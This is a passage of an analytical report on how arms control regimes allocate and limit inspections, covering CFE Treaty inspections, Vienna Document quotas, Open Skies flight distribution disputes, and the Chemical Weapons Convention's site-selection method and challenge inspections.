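| Period | Declared sites | Challenge inspections | Reduction inspections | Americans on other countries' teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, July to November 1992 | 43 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Year to November 1993 | 16 | 2 | 49 | 86 |
| Year to November 1994 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 89 |
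| Year to November 1995 | 14 | 1 | 41 | 50 |
| Check of reduced levels, November 1995 to March 1996 | 31 | 7 | None listed | 56 |

The inspections in the first two columns count against the quotas, and their numbers follow the treaty's percentages. The United States made 44 of these inspections in the four-month baseline period, between 15 and 18 in each year of reductions, and 38 when the percentage rose again for the final check. In the three years of reductions, it led 137 reduction inspections and 50 quota inspections. As under the INF Treaty, most inspections took place outside the quota while countries were still destroying weapons.

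The United States used 44 of its 45 baseline inspections. Eastern countries used only about two-thirds of the 34 available to them at American sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they were clearly falling behind by August 1992, and the American agency reduced the number of liaison officers it kept on standby in Europe. Russia made ten of the 23 eastern visits to American forces, Hungary, Bulgaria, Poland and Czechoslovakia made three each, and Romania made one. Inspectors went to 21 sites in Germany, one in Belgium and one in Luxembourg, and none in Turkey, Greece or Norway.

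Money probably explains much of the difference. Inspecting countries paid for their teams' travel to the border, so eastern teams visited several sites on each trip. They made nine trips to inspect 23 American sites, while the Americans made 33 trips for 44 inspections. Some eastern inspectors may also have seen less need for inspections. A Bulgarian inspector in Belgium said that signing the treaty had achieved its main goal and that "the inspections were merely a formality".

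The only American challenge inspection of the baseline period counted against both quotas but gave inspectors access to only part of a site. On 11 August 1992 a team arrived in Minsk and asked to see what appeared to be an undeclared tank store at Urechye in Belarus. Belarusian officials agreed two hours later. The escorts explained that the tanks belonged to a reserve base that Belarus was due to declare within days. They showed the team the tank store but kept the inspectors out of the areas belonging to two declared units at the same site. The inspectors would have needed two more inspections to see those units.

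National teams had carried out more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds by November 1995, with disputes in fewer than 50, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*. Zellner and Dunay (1998), in *When the Past Meets the Future*, put the total at about 3,000 by 1997. Two years later Dunay and Zellner, in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, put it at almost 4,000. The yearly rate seems to have fallen by nearly half once most of the reductions were over.

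A dispute rate below 2% is encouraging, but it depends partly on how strictly inspectors read the treaty. In September 1992 one Russian team leader recorded four disputes during visits to American sites. He argued that some American engineering vehicles were tanks and that ambulances built on an armoured personnel carrier should count as personnel carriers. He also wanted access to an ammunition area that the Americans considered a separate site. A more lenient inspector might have reported none of these disputes, and the rate would have been lower even though the countries were doing the same things.

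### The 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty

The division into two groups made less and less sense as former Warsaw Pact countries applied to join NATO. It had also worked unevenly from the beginning. Zellner and Dunay observe that NATO members divided the treaty's obligations among themselves fairly easily because they had a working alliance. The eastern countries had none, and they argued vigorously over who got what.

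In November 1999 the members signed an agreement to adapt the treaty. It would have replaced the limits for the two groups with national limits on each country's weapons and territorial limits on the weapons within its borders. Dunay explains in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* that it would also have allowed other European countries to join.

When governments agreed on the scope of the talks in 1996, they said that the rules on information and verification should stay as they were. That would have been hard to do while abolishing the groups, because the rules on dividing inspections and on visits within a group depended on them. Countries would have needed another way to decide who could inspect whom, and Russia would have lost the special limit on its inspections in Poland, which came from an alliance that had dissolved in 1991.

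None of this took effect, because every signatory had to ratify the agreement first. Three years after the signing, only Belarus and Ukraine had done so. NATO members were waiting for Russia to bring its forces in the North Caucasus within the treaty's limits and to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile, the 1990 rules, with their two groups, remained in force.

### The Vienna Document's smaller quotas

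European countries also inspect each other under the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement on military openness. It dates from 1990 and its current version from 2011. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including many that never joined the CFE Treaty. Its predecessor, the Stockholm Document of 1986, led to so few inspections that no European country set up a full-time agency for them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

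The Vienna Document provides for two kinds of visit. In an *inspection*, a team goes to an area to check what military activity is taking place there. In an *evaluation visit*, a team goes to a particular unit to check the information its government has reported about it. Under a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2006) instruction, the American military assigns both to a single agency, which also escorts foreign teams.

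Under the 2011 text, a country does not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. It must also accept one evaluation visit for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 a year. A country with 300 units must accept five evaluation visits, and one with 900 or more must accept 15. The CFE Treaty's percentage-based quotas had no such ceiling.

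Under the Vienna Document, any three of the other 56 countries can use up a host's three inspections by the end of January, and the host can then refuse everybody else until the following year. NATO's committee can stop its members from wasting visits on the same place, but it has no control over countries outside the alliance. The Vienna Document has no equivalent of the CFE Treaty's five-visit limit. Such a limit would achieve nothing with a quota this small, because three governments friendly to a large country could close it to inspection for the rest of the year by making one visit each.

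Even a government that saved its inspections could not have used them to follow a long crisis. An inspection team has 48 hours in the area it chooses, so three inspections give outsiders at most six days of observation a year. During the crises over Ukraine, governments used other parts of the Vienna Document that have no quota. In March 2014, as Russia was taking control of Crimea, Ukraine used a voluntary provision to invite military visitors from other OSCE countries, but armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. In April 2021, and again in February 2022, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the build-up of its forces near the border, and Russia stayed away from the meetings called to discuss it.

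A larger quota could have given governments without good satellites their own evidence of the 2021 build-up, but it would not have got anyone past the armed men in Crimea. Western governments repeatedly proposed more inspections, but any change to the document needs the agreement of every OSCE member, including Russia. The 2011 quotas were still in place when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

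### Russia leaves the CFE Treaty

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, which stopped western inspections in Russia. It said it had done enough to withdraw its forces from neighbouring countries and that NATO had no good reason to delay ratifying the 1999 agreement. It also objected that neither version of the treaty covered the Baltic states, which had joined NATO. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia considered the inspections too intrusive and had previously tried to obstruct western ones when it could.

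NATO decided to keep applying the treaty for the time being, and the committee now had far fewer inspections to divide. An American cable published by WikiLeaks (2007) describes a plan for inspections in the eastern countries other than Russia. Each ally would receive one to carry out, and eight more would go to a group of nine countries that included the United States, Germany, France, Britain, Turkey, Poland and Romania. The last two were now sharing NATO's inspections while still belonging to the treaty's eastern group. In 1992 the United States alone had received 45 inspections for a four-month period.

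Russia formally withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and NATO's members suspended their participation on 7 December that year, according to NTI. By then, Russia had not accepted the treaty's inspections for 16 years.

The committee has outlasted the system NATO created it for. A year before the suspension, NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* still described the committee as the alliance's main body for decisions on carrying out and verifying conventional arms control. All the allies sit on it, and it reports to NATO's governing council. It no longer has CFE inspections to divide, but allies still need to coordinate their visits under the Vienna Document, where an unnecessary inspection uses up a third of a country's yearly quota.

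## The Open Skies Treaty: flight quotas divided by yearly agreement

The Treaty on Open Skies, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in March 1992, lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. Inspectors under the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document visit places on the ground. President Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Moscow rejected them as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The treaty entered into force in January 2002 and had 34 members until the United States left in 2020.

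A country planning a flight gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. It presents its route at least 24 hours before take-off and must finish within 96 hours of arriving. The aircraft may fly over any part of the host's territory, and the host can ask for changes only for reasons of safety or logistics. The treaty limits the cameras to a resolution of 30 cm. The host gets a copy of the images, and any other member can buy one.

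Spitzer (2018) writes in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the negotiators wanted images sharp enough to identify a military vehicle but not to show details such as a tank's antenna. The host learns the route 24 hours before take-off, which gives it time to cover sensitive equipment. The flights are therefore better for tracking slow changes at airfields, ports and barracks than for finding something a country can hide in a day.

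### Passive quotas and territory

Each member has a permanent passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year. The treaty's Annex A, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, lists the original quotas. The United States has a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus, which formed a group, share a quota of 42. The quota is 12 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, seven for Norway, and four or six for most of the others. Portugal has the smallest quota, at two.

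The Arms Control Association describes these quotas as loosely based on size, and the link is weak. Spain is about 40% larger than Germany but accepts a third as many flights. Canada is slightly larger than the United States but accepts fewer than a third as many. The United States has the same quota as Russia and Belarus together, probably more because of political parity than geography.

Annex A also sets a maximum distance for flights from each airfield, which offsets some of the differences. The table uses rounded areas and assumes every flight covers the longest distance available in that country.

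| Country | Passive quota | Flights per million km² | Longest flight | Km of route per 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 2.4 | 6,500 km | 16 |
| United States | 42 | 4.3 | 4,900 km | 21 |
| Canada | 12 | 1.2 | 6,000 km | 7 |
| Germany | 12 | 34 | 1,200 km | 40 |
| Spain | 4 | 8 | 1,300 km | 10 |
| Hungary | 4 | 43 | 860 km | 37 |
| Portugal | 2 | 22 | 1,700 km | 37 |

Relative to its area, Germany accepts about 14 times as many flights as Russia and Belarus, but only about 2.5 times as many kilometres of flight. Hungary and Portugal, which are almost the same size, have different quotas but the same coverage. The number of flights is therefore a poor guide to how much of a country outsiders can see.

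### Who may fly over whom

A country's total active quota cannot exceed its passive quota, so a government that wants to make more flights over other countries has to accept more over its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on Open Skies* gives the other main rules in Article III. Each country has the right to fly over another as often as the other may fly over it. A country's flights over any one other country may not exceed half of its own active quota or half of the other's passive quota, whichever is less, with the halves rounded up.

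Under the half rule, one country can make at most two of the four flights over Spain, or four of the seven over Norway. Poland, with a quota of six, can make at most three flights over Russia and Belarus, although half of those two countries' shared passive quota is 21. Unlike the CFE Treaty's half rule, this rule applies to the country making the flights, so a friendly host cannot waive it. Two countries friendly to the host could still use up a small quota between them.

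When several countries share a flight, it counts against each participant's active quota but uses only one flight from the host's passive quota. For 2005, the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision No. 14/04/rev.1 To The Treaty On Open Skies* gave Germany three flights over Russia and Belarus. Germany shared one with France and another with Spain and Latvia. The four countries used six flights from their active quotas, but Russia and Belarus had to accept only three.

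### The 75% rule and the first distribution

The negotiators phased the quotas in. At first, a country had to accept no more than 75% of its passive quota, rounded down. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia with Belarus, so each had to accept up to 31 flights. A quota of 12 fell to nine, and Portugal's quota of two fell to one. The full quotas applied from 2006.

Annex A also divided the first period's flights by country. Eleven countries or groups received a total of 28 flights over Russia and Belarus: eight for the United States; three each for Britain, France and Germany; two each for Canada, Italy, Norway and Turkey; and one each for Benelux, Denmark and Poland. Russia and Belarus received the only four flights over the United States.

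| Country observed | Passive quota | Limit under the 75% rule | Flights in the first distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| France | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Canada | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Spain | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The United States and Russia had the same legal obligation to accept flights, but states requested seven times as many flights over Russia and Belarus as over the United States. Requests followed the old division of Europe more closely than the size of the quotas. The quotas for Ukraine and Hungary were full, while no state asked to fly over Spain or Portugal. The nine flights over Ukraine met 11 requests only because the United States shared a flight with Canada, and Italy shared one with Turkey.

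States also did not have to use their right to equal numbers. The United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which together received only four over the United States. They could have claimed more, but each extra flight would have come out of the same active quota they used to observe NATO's forces in Europe.

The negotiators wrote this distribution in 1992, ten years before the treaty took effect, so it shows what governments wanted then. Later flights were distributed just as unevenly. NATO's members agreed not to fly over one another, as they had with CFE inspections. In 2017 American aircrews made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia used all 42 of its flights on NATO countries, but only seven were over the United States, according to Spitzer. The half rule would have allowed 21. Since its allies did not fly over it, the United States was unlikely ever to receive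 all 42 flights it had promised to accept.

The passive quotas in Annex A add up to 225 flights a year, not counting the countries that joined later. In 2017 the members flew about 100 flights.

### Dividing the flights each October

The passive quotas stay the same from year to year, but the members must agree annually on who will fly over whom. They do this in the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which decides by consensus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*.

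In the OSCE's *Quota distribution* (2010), the German delegation described how countries divided the yearly flight quotas. The commission had agreed on a timetable in 2004. From 2006, officials from the capitals and the national verification agencies met for two days to settle the following year's flights and draft a schedule. The commission adopted the result in October and rarely had to change it. Many countries applied to fly over the same few places, but sharing had allowed every request to be met up to then.

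Sharing also helped countries without suitable aircraft. Between 2002 and 2019, European countries and Canada made 57 flights on American aircraft, according to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020). The United States made 89 shared flights over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine using European aircraft.

The members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus. In the spring and early summer of 2014, during the war in eastern Ukraine, Western countries made about 20 flights over the Russian side of the border. The Vienna Document's limit of three inspections a year would not have allowed a similar number.

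### The 500 km limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In June 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 km. The treaty's Annex A allows flights of at least 5,000 km from any airfield in Russia and Belarus, so other members had expected to cover much more of the region in one mission.

Russia blamed a Polish flight that had followed a long zigzag route in April 2014, saying it had disrupted Kaliningrad's airport and restricted civilian air traffic. Russia also argued that the number of flights had not changed and that 500 km was enough to observe the region effectively. Kaliningrad is only about 200 km from east to west, so a 500 km route can cross it more than twice.

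The other members replied that the treaty sets maximum distances for each airfield and gives the host no right to add a shorter one for a particular region. They also said that the limit reduced coverage of a militarily sensitive area. They have the stronger case on the text, because Russia could ask for changes to a particular route on safety grounds, but a standing limit applies even when a route poses no danger. Graef suggests that if air traffic was Russia's only concern, the members could have extended the treaty's special procedures for distant territories to places like Kaliningrad.

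The limit did not change any quota, but countries now needed more flights to cover the same distance over Kaliningrad. A country that wanted 1,000 km of images needed two flights, which used two from its own active quota and two from Russia's passive quota. Poland, with at most three flights over Russia and Belarus, would have had only one left for the rest of the two countries.

The United States responded with its own restrictions, including a limit on the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and the removal of overnight accommodation at two air bases, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. Both countries still had to accept 42 flights. In February 2020 Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to make a joint flight of 505 km over Kaliningrad, 5 km over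 its limit. Russia's reasons were unclear, and the flight did not settle whether it had the right to impose a limit.

### How one request stopped the flights in 2018

The most damaging dispute followed Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of the border with a country that has not joined it. In May 2010 Russia used this rule to reject a route near Abkhazia proposed by the United States and Romania. The other members considered Abkhazia part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty, so they thought the rule did not apply.

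Until 2011 Russia made one flight a year over Georgia, even after the war, always together with Britain. In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would accept no more flights with Russian participation and would make none over Russia. The Georgian Institute of Politics (2018) considered this legal because Russia had broken the agreement first. Spitzer points out that the treaty does not provide for such a step.

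For several years the dispute did little damage, because Russia did not insist on a flight. In 2016 it asked for one but dropped the request, according to Agenda.ge's *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme* (2018). In October 2017 neither side gave way. The members approve each year's flights as one package, and Georgia refused to approve any package with a Russian flight over its territory. The members had made about 100 regular flights in 2017, but this disagreement over one flight stopped them all in 2018. Countries still held training flights to keep their crews in practice.

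The loss was greatest for countries without their own reconnaissance satellites. Senator Bob Corker said that the United States could manage without the images but that the interruption hurt 32 other members, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018).

On 22 October 2018 the commission agreed on flights for 2019 because Russia had not asked for one over Georgia. Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem* (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry still blamed the lost year on Georgia's "gross, totally unjustifiable breach of its obligations". The dispute was unresolved, so another Russian request to fly over Georgia could have stopped the flights again in any later year.

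Under Article III of the treaty, if the members cannot agree within three weeks on the flights for a particular country, the previous year's distribution for that country remains unchanged. Applied to Georgia, this rule would have carried over a distribution with no Russian flight, and the rest of the programme could have continued. Spitzer's detailed account of the deadlock does not mention the rule, and Graef writes that flights cannot take place without a consensus.

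A possible explanation is that the rule deals with one country at a time, while the members were used to adopting a single package. Russia also had reason to resist the rule, which would have given Georgia what it wanted. If applying the rule required a commission decision, Russia could have blocked that too.

A quota that members divide every year therefore needs a default that takes effect without another vote and lets undisputed flights go ahead. If the default repeats last year's distribution, it favours whichever country was satisfied with it, and a government that once kept a rival out could do so indefinitely. A default that gave each applicant one flight until the quota ran out would have favoured Russia. Georgia would probably have refused Russia's flight, but about 100 others could have gone ahead while the two countries argued.

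### Two withdrawals and the flights that remain

In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left on 22 November. The remaining members had already agreed on the flights for 2021, with Russia moving its flights over the United States to Europe. Graef had estimated that this would affect about six flights a year. The move required no change to the treaty, because Russia and Belarus had not reached the half limit in most European countries.

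He saw a greater danger in Georgia, which had to accept four flights a year. Friendly countries had apparently helped keep Russian flights out of Georgia by applying for enough flights to fill that quota. Without American applications, one of the four might go to Russia, which could cause another deadlock.

When the United States left, the treaty also lost aircraft that could fly more than 6,000 km. Some of the European aircraft had a range of less than 3,000 km, so they could not fly the full distances allowed over Siberia. The remaining members could ask Russia to provide an aircraft or new places to refuel, but otherwise they would have had to make fewer or shorter flights there.

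Russia then demanded written promises that the other members would not pass images of its territory to the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected Russia's deadline but offered further talks. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that the United States would not return, and Russia left on 18 December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

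Russia's departure caused the yearly talks to fail a second time. In October 2021 some members applied to fly over Russia in 2022, although Russia would have left the treaty by then. Russia refused, and the members still had no agreement at the end of the year. Repeating the previous year's distribution would not have helped much, because it included flights over Russia. A default distribution needs rules for both the flights over a departing member and the flights that member would have made.

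Of the 32 countries left in the treaty after Russia withdrew, only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine are outside NATO today. Few places are left to observe, because NATO members do not fly over one another, the treaty's unarmed aircraft cannot enter a war zone, and Belarus said it would neither make nor accept flights in 2022.

Fourteen countries were to share three observation flights over Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2026. The Bosnian defence ministry announced a German flight for May, with Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary taking part, according to Dnevni avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo*. A flight on a Turkish aircraft, with Britain and Slovakia, was due in June, according to RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna*. Romania planned another for September with the Benelux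 countries, Spain and Portugal, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*. Sharing flights once let many countries observe Russia without exceeding its quota, and it now helps them keep their crews trained when they have few countries left to fly over.

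## The Chemical Weapons Convention: ceilings for each plant and each country

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for an international body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member countries therefore have no active quotas to divide, and a country's allies cannot use up the inspections it must accept. Under Open Skies, by contrast, members had to agree each year on who would observe whom, and one disputed request to fly over Georgia stopped the 2018 flights. Members of the chemical convention argue instead about how the OPCW picks sites and how many inspections it should pay for.

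Most of the sites belong to private companies with lawful businesses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, but industry also uses it to make plastics, and a pesticide plant may have much of the equipment needed to make a nerve agent. A banned missile was itself a violation of the INF Treaty, but a chemical inspector usually finds legal products and has to judge whether the plant's equipment and output match what its government declared. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine inspections as cooperative events.

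### Limits for each plant

The convention's Verification Annex sorts plants by the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and toxins with very few peaceful uses, such as VX and ricin. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and ingredients with a modest commercial market, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A fourth category, *other chemical production facilities*, covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, except plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

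The table gives the rules in OPCW's text of the convention for the three commercial categories.

| Category | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Most visits to one site a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
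| Other production sites | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

The convention sets no numerical limit on inspections of Schedule 1 facilities. The OPCW bases the number and length of inspections on the risk at each facility, and it can also leave monitoring instruments there. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

Every Schedule 2 site above the threshold receives an initial inspection, during which the team assesses the risk based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can produce, and how easily it could switch to making weapons. The OPCW then decides how often to return, up to twice a year. Unlike the IAEA's effort formulas, this ceiling does not rise with the amount of material. A site with 11 tonnes of a chemical and one with 11,000 tonnes have the same maximum of two visits, or eight days of inspection, a year.

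A Schedule 3 or other production site can receive at most two days of inspection a year, and the inspectors have weaker powers there. They need the host's agreement to see records, while at Schedule 2 sites the host must provide records as appropriate. Sampling is optional, whereas at Schedule 2 sites inspectors must take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. The longer notice, five days, could also give a cheating company time to stop a suspicious process and flush the pipes, though traces might remain.

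### The national ceiling

Schedule 3 and other production sites also share a national ceiling on the number of inspections a country must accept each calendar year. The ceiling is three plus 5% of the number of these sites the country has declared, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Declared sites | Three plus 5% | Yearly ceiling | Highest possible coverage | Average gap between visits to a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
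| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 6% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |

The coverage figures assume that the OPCW uses the whole ceiling and never visits a site twice in the same year. The ceiling stops rising once a country has 340 sites. It doesn't cover Schedule 2 sites, so a country with ten of them could receive up to 20 more visits there.

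The 5% applies to all declared sites, including some that make too little to be inspected. A company must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, but inspectors may visit only if the site makes more than 200 tonnes. A country with many small plants can therefore have a higher ceiling than it would if only inspectable sites counted.

The share of sites inspected falls even before the limit of 20 applies, because the three extra inspections are spread over more sites as the list grows. If inspectors choose at random, a plant secretly making a nerve agent has a 20% chance of being visited within a year in a country with 20 sites, 8% in one with 100 and 2% in one with 1,000. Under the CFE Treaty, by contrast, a country with ten times as many objects had to accept about ten times as many visits.

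If cheating grows with the size of the industry, inspectors are more likely to visit a violating plant in the large country. With 1% of sites in violation, a country with 100 sites has one violating plant, and inspectors have an 8% chance of visiting it. A country with 1,000 sites has ten, and 20 visits have about an 18% chance of reaching at least one. But a single secret plant could be enough for a government that wants chemical weapons, so the 2% chance of visiting any one plant in the large country is the more worrying figure.

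The ceiling prevents a few big industries from taking up most of the inspectors' time. Without it, a country with 1,000 sites would receive 80 inspections a year at 8% coverage, more than a third of the 210 that the OPCW planned worldwide for 2026 in all categories. Smaller industries would then get much less attention, even though they can also hide a weapons plant.

### How a computer picks the sites

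The convention requires the OPCW to select Schedule 3 and other production sites at random, for example with special software. The OPCW must also take into account fair geographical spread and what it knows about each site. For other production sites, members' proposals are also supposed to count.

Inspections of these other sites began in 2000. At first, the OPCW picked a country at random, with every country equally likely, and then picked a site at random within it, according to an OPCW presentation. A site in a country with four sites was therefore 225 times as likely to be picked as a site in a country with 900.

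In 2004 the United States and Switzerland proposed giving more weight to countries with more inspectable sites. According to WikiLeaks' *Cable 04THEHAGUE349*, an American report on a workshop about the plan, this would have moved inspections away from countries with small industries without overwhelming those with the largest. The proposal also limited the points that OPCW staff could assign to a site and made room for proposals from each member. The workshop helped delegates understand the method's history and the reasons for it, but serious political disagreements remained.

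The members still had no agreement in 2007, so the OPCW's Director-General introduced an interim method, which applied from 2008. It uses a single weighted draw. Each country receives geographical points equal to

1 + ½√n,

where n is the number of its inspectable sites in the draw. A country's share of the total points is its geographical share of the draw. The table compares three ways of dividing a draw among three imaginary countries.

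| Inspectable sites | Equal chance for each country | Square-root formula | In proportion to sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| 900 | 33% | 67% | 90% |

The square root is a compromise between treating countries equally and treating plants equally. If geography were the only factor, a plant in the smallest of these countries would still be about 28 times as likely to be inspected as one in the largest.

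Geography determines half of each country's chance of selection. The other half uses the same formula, but with the sum of the sites' risk scores in place of n. A site's risk score reflects the number of relevant plants, the amount they produce, the type of product and the time since the last inspection. Sites score higher if they make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Output of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year is weighted more heavily than smaller or larger amounts, presumably because the largest plants tend to make one bulk product and are harder to convert.

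Governments wanted more inspections at the riskiest sites, and in 2011 the Director-General revised the method. Under the new method, described in its *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the OPCW divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by risk score. It sets aside some visits for repeat inspections, then draws 85% of the rest from the top thirds, 10% from the middle thirds and 5% from the bottom thirds. The OPCW's forecast assumed 127 inspections of these sites a year, 15% of them repeats. That leaves 108 first visits, of which about 92 go to top-third sites, 11 to the middle and five to the bottom. Even the lowest-risk plant therefore has some chance of a visit.

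Because sites are divided into thirds within each country, a third of a country's sites go into the top group even if all of them are low-risk. Another country's bottom third may contain plants with higher scores. Dividing sites this way keeps the geographical spread of inspections about the same as before, which probably made the change easier to accept, but it sends some inspectors to less relevant plants. The OPCW expected 16% of inspections to go to sites with a score below 10, and 54% to sites with a score of 100 or more.

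The convention required members to decide in its third year how their proposals would affect the draw. By 2011 they had not done so, and the revised method leaves the proposals out. Including them would bring back part of the old problem of who inspects whom, since each government could push inspectors towards its rivals' factories. This interim method was still in use 11 years after it took effect, when the OPCW published its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). The members never formally settled the dispute, but unlike the Open Skies members, they had a default that let inspections continue.

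### The budget decides how many inspections take place

The ceilings leave room for far more inspections than the OPCW carries out. If 80 countries each had 20 declared sites, only 1,600 in all, their ceilings would allow 320 visits a year. The convention requires the OPCW's budget to include a separate programme for each commercial category, so the members decide together how much inspection to fund.

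Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, according to India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025). It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, about 130 of them at other production sites. OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its latest two-year budget. The budget decision does not divide these totals among the four categories. If other production sites keep their 2024–2025 share, they will receive about 137 inspections in 2026 and 157 in 2027.

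By the end of 2007, inspectors had visited 521 of more than 4,560 inspectable sites in this category, or about 11% in almost eight years, according to Sengupta (2018). At 137 visits a year, and with the same number of sites, an average site would be inspected about once every 33 years. Guidance for companies from DESNZ, the British energy ministry, says that inspections are meant to build confidence and deter violations. Inspections this rare can deter only a company or government that fears even a small chance of exposure.

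India regretted the cut to 210 and argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections without increasing its budget in cash terms. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports a return to 241. The budget gives their case some support, because industry inspections rise by 15% between 2026 and 2027 while verification funding rises by only 3%, from €33.2 million to €34.2 million. The comparison is rough, since this funding also covers other verification work and the 2027 figure is provisional. Approved inspections also depend on members paying on time, and 32 members were in arrears when the OPCW adopted the budget.

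### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

The two-visit limit on each plant does not apply to challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, as often as it likes, and the host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

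No government is known to have used its right to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory" 23 years after the convention took effect. The drafters had expected challenge inspections to cover what routine visits miss, especially plants that a government leaves off its list.

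A likely reason governments avoid asking the OPCW for challenge inspections is that a request is a formal accusation. The government has to specify the suspected violation and provide the information behind its suspicion, which may mean revealing intelligence. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without ever asking for an inspection. The number of inspections allowed cannot explain this reluctance, because American teams made 16 challenge inspections under the CFE Treaty between 1992 and 1996, although each one used up a routine visit.

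The accuser also has to consider that inspectors may find nothing, which could make a guilty government look innocent. The host must learn the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and it can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. That adds up to five days, the same notice a bulk chemical plant gets before a routine visit. The host has to record departures from the site until inspectors reach the perimeter, where they can check vehicles as they leave, but a small quantity of a chemical may be easy to destroy inside. The host can also restrict access to protect national security, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

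Evidence can easily disappear even when a government is cooperating, as inspectors found in January 2026 under Syria's new government. They went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which they had known about since August but couldn't visit until the area was safe. When they arrived, officials told them that the cylinders were gone, and later that they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

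Fear of retaliation may also deter requests. A country that asks to inspect a rival's laboratory invites a request to inspect one of its own, and without a quota the exchange could continue indefinitely. A limit might make the first request less risky, but no government has tested this.

Governments also have less confrontational options. They can ask for clarification through the Executive Council, as Mauritania, Chad and Benin did over allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026 five European governments asked Russia for clarification after concluding that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a toxin, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Ukraine invited OPCW experts three times, and they confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained a riot control agent. These options suit many recent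 cases better than a challenge inspection, which needs a place to inspect. An accuser may have a victim or a battlefield sample without knowing where the chemical was made.

A more favourable explanation is that the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations without being used. Von Stengel's model allows for this, because a country in it complies while an inspection remains available. But that country believes the inspector will act, and after almost 30 years without a request, a government planning a secret plant has good reason to doubt that. The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria's previous government from withholding information about the extent of its chemical weapons programme after joining the convention in 2013.

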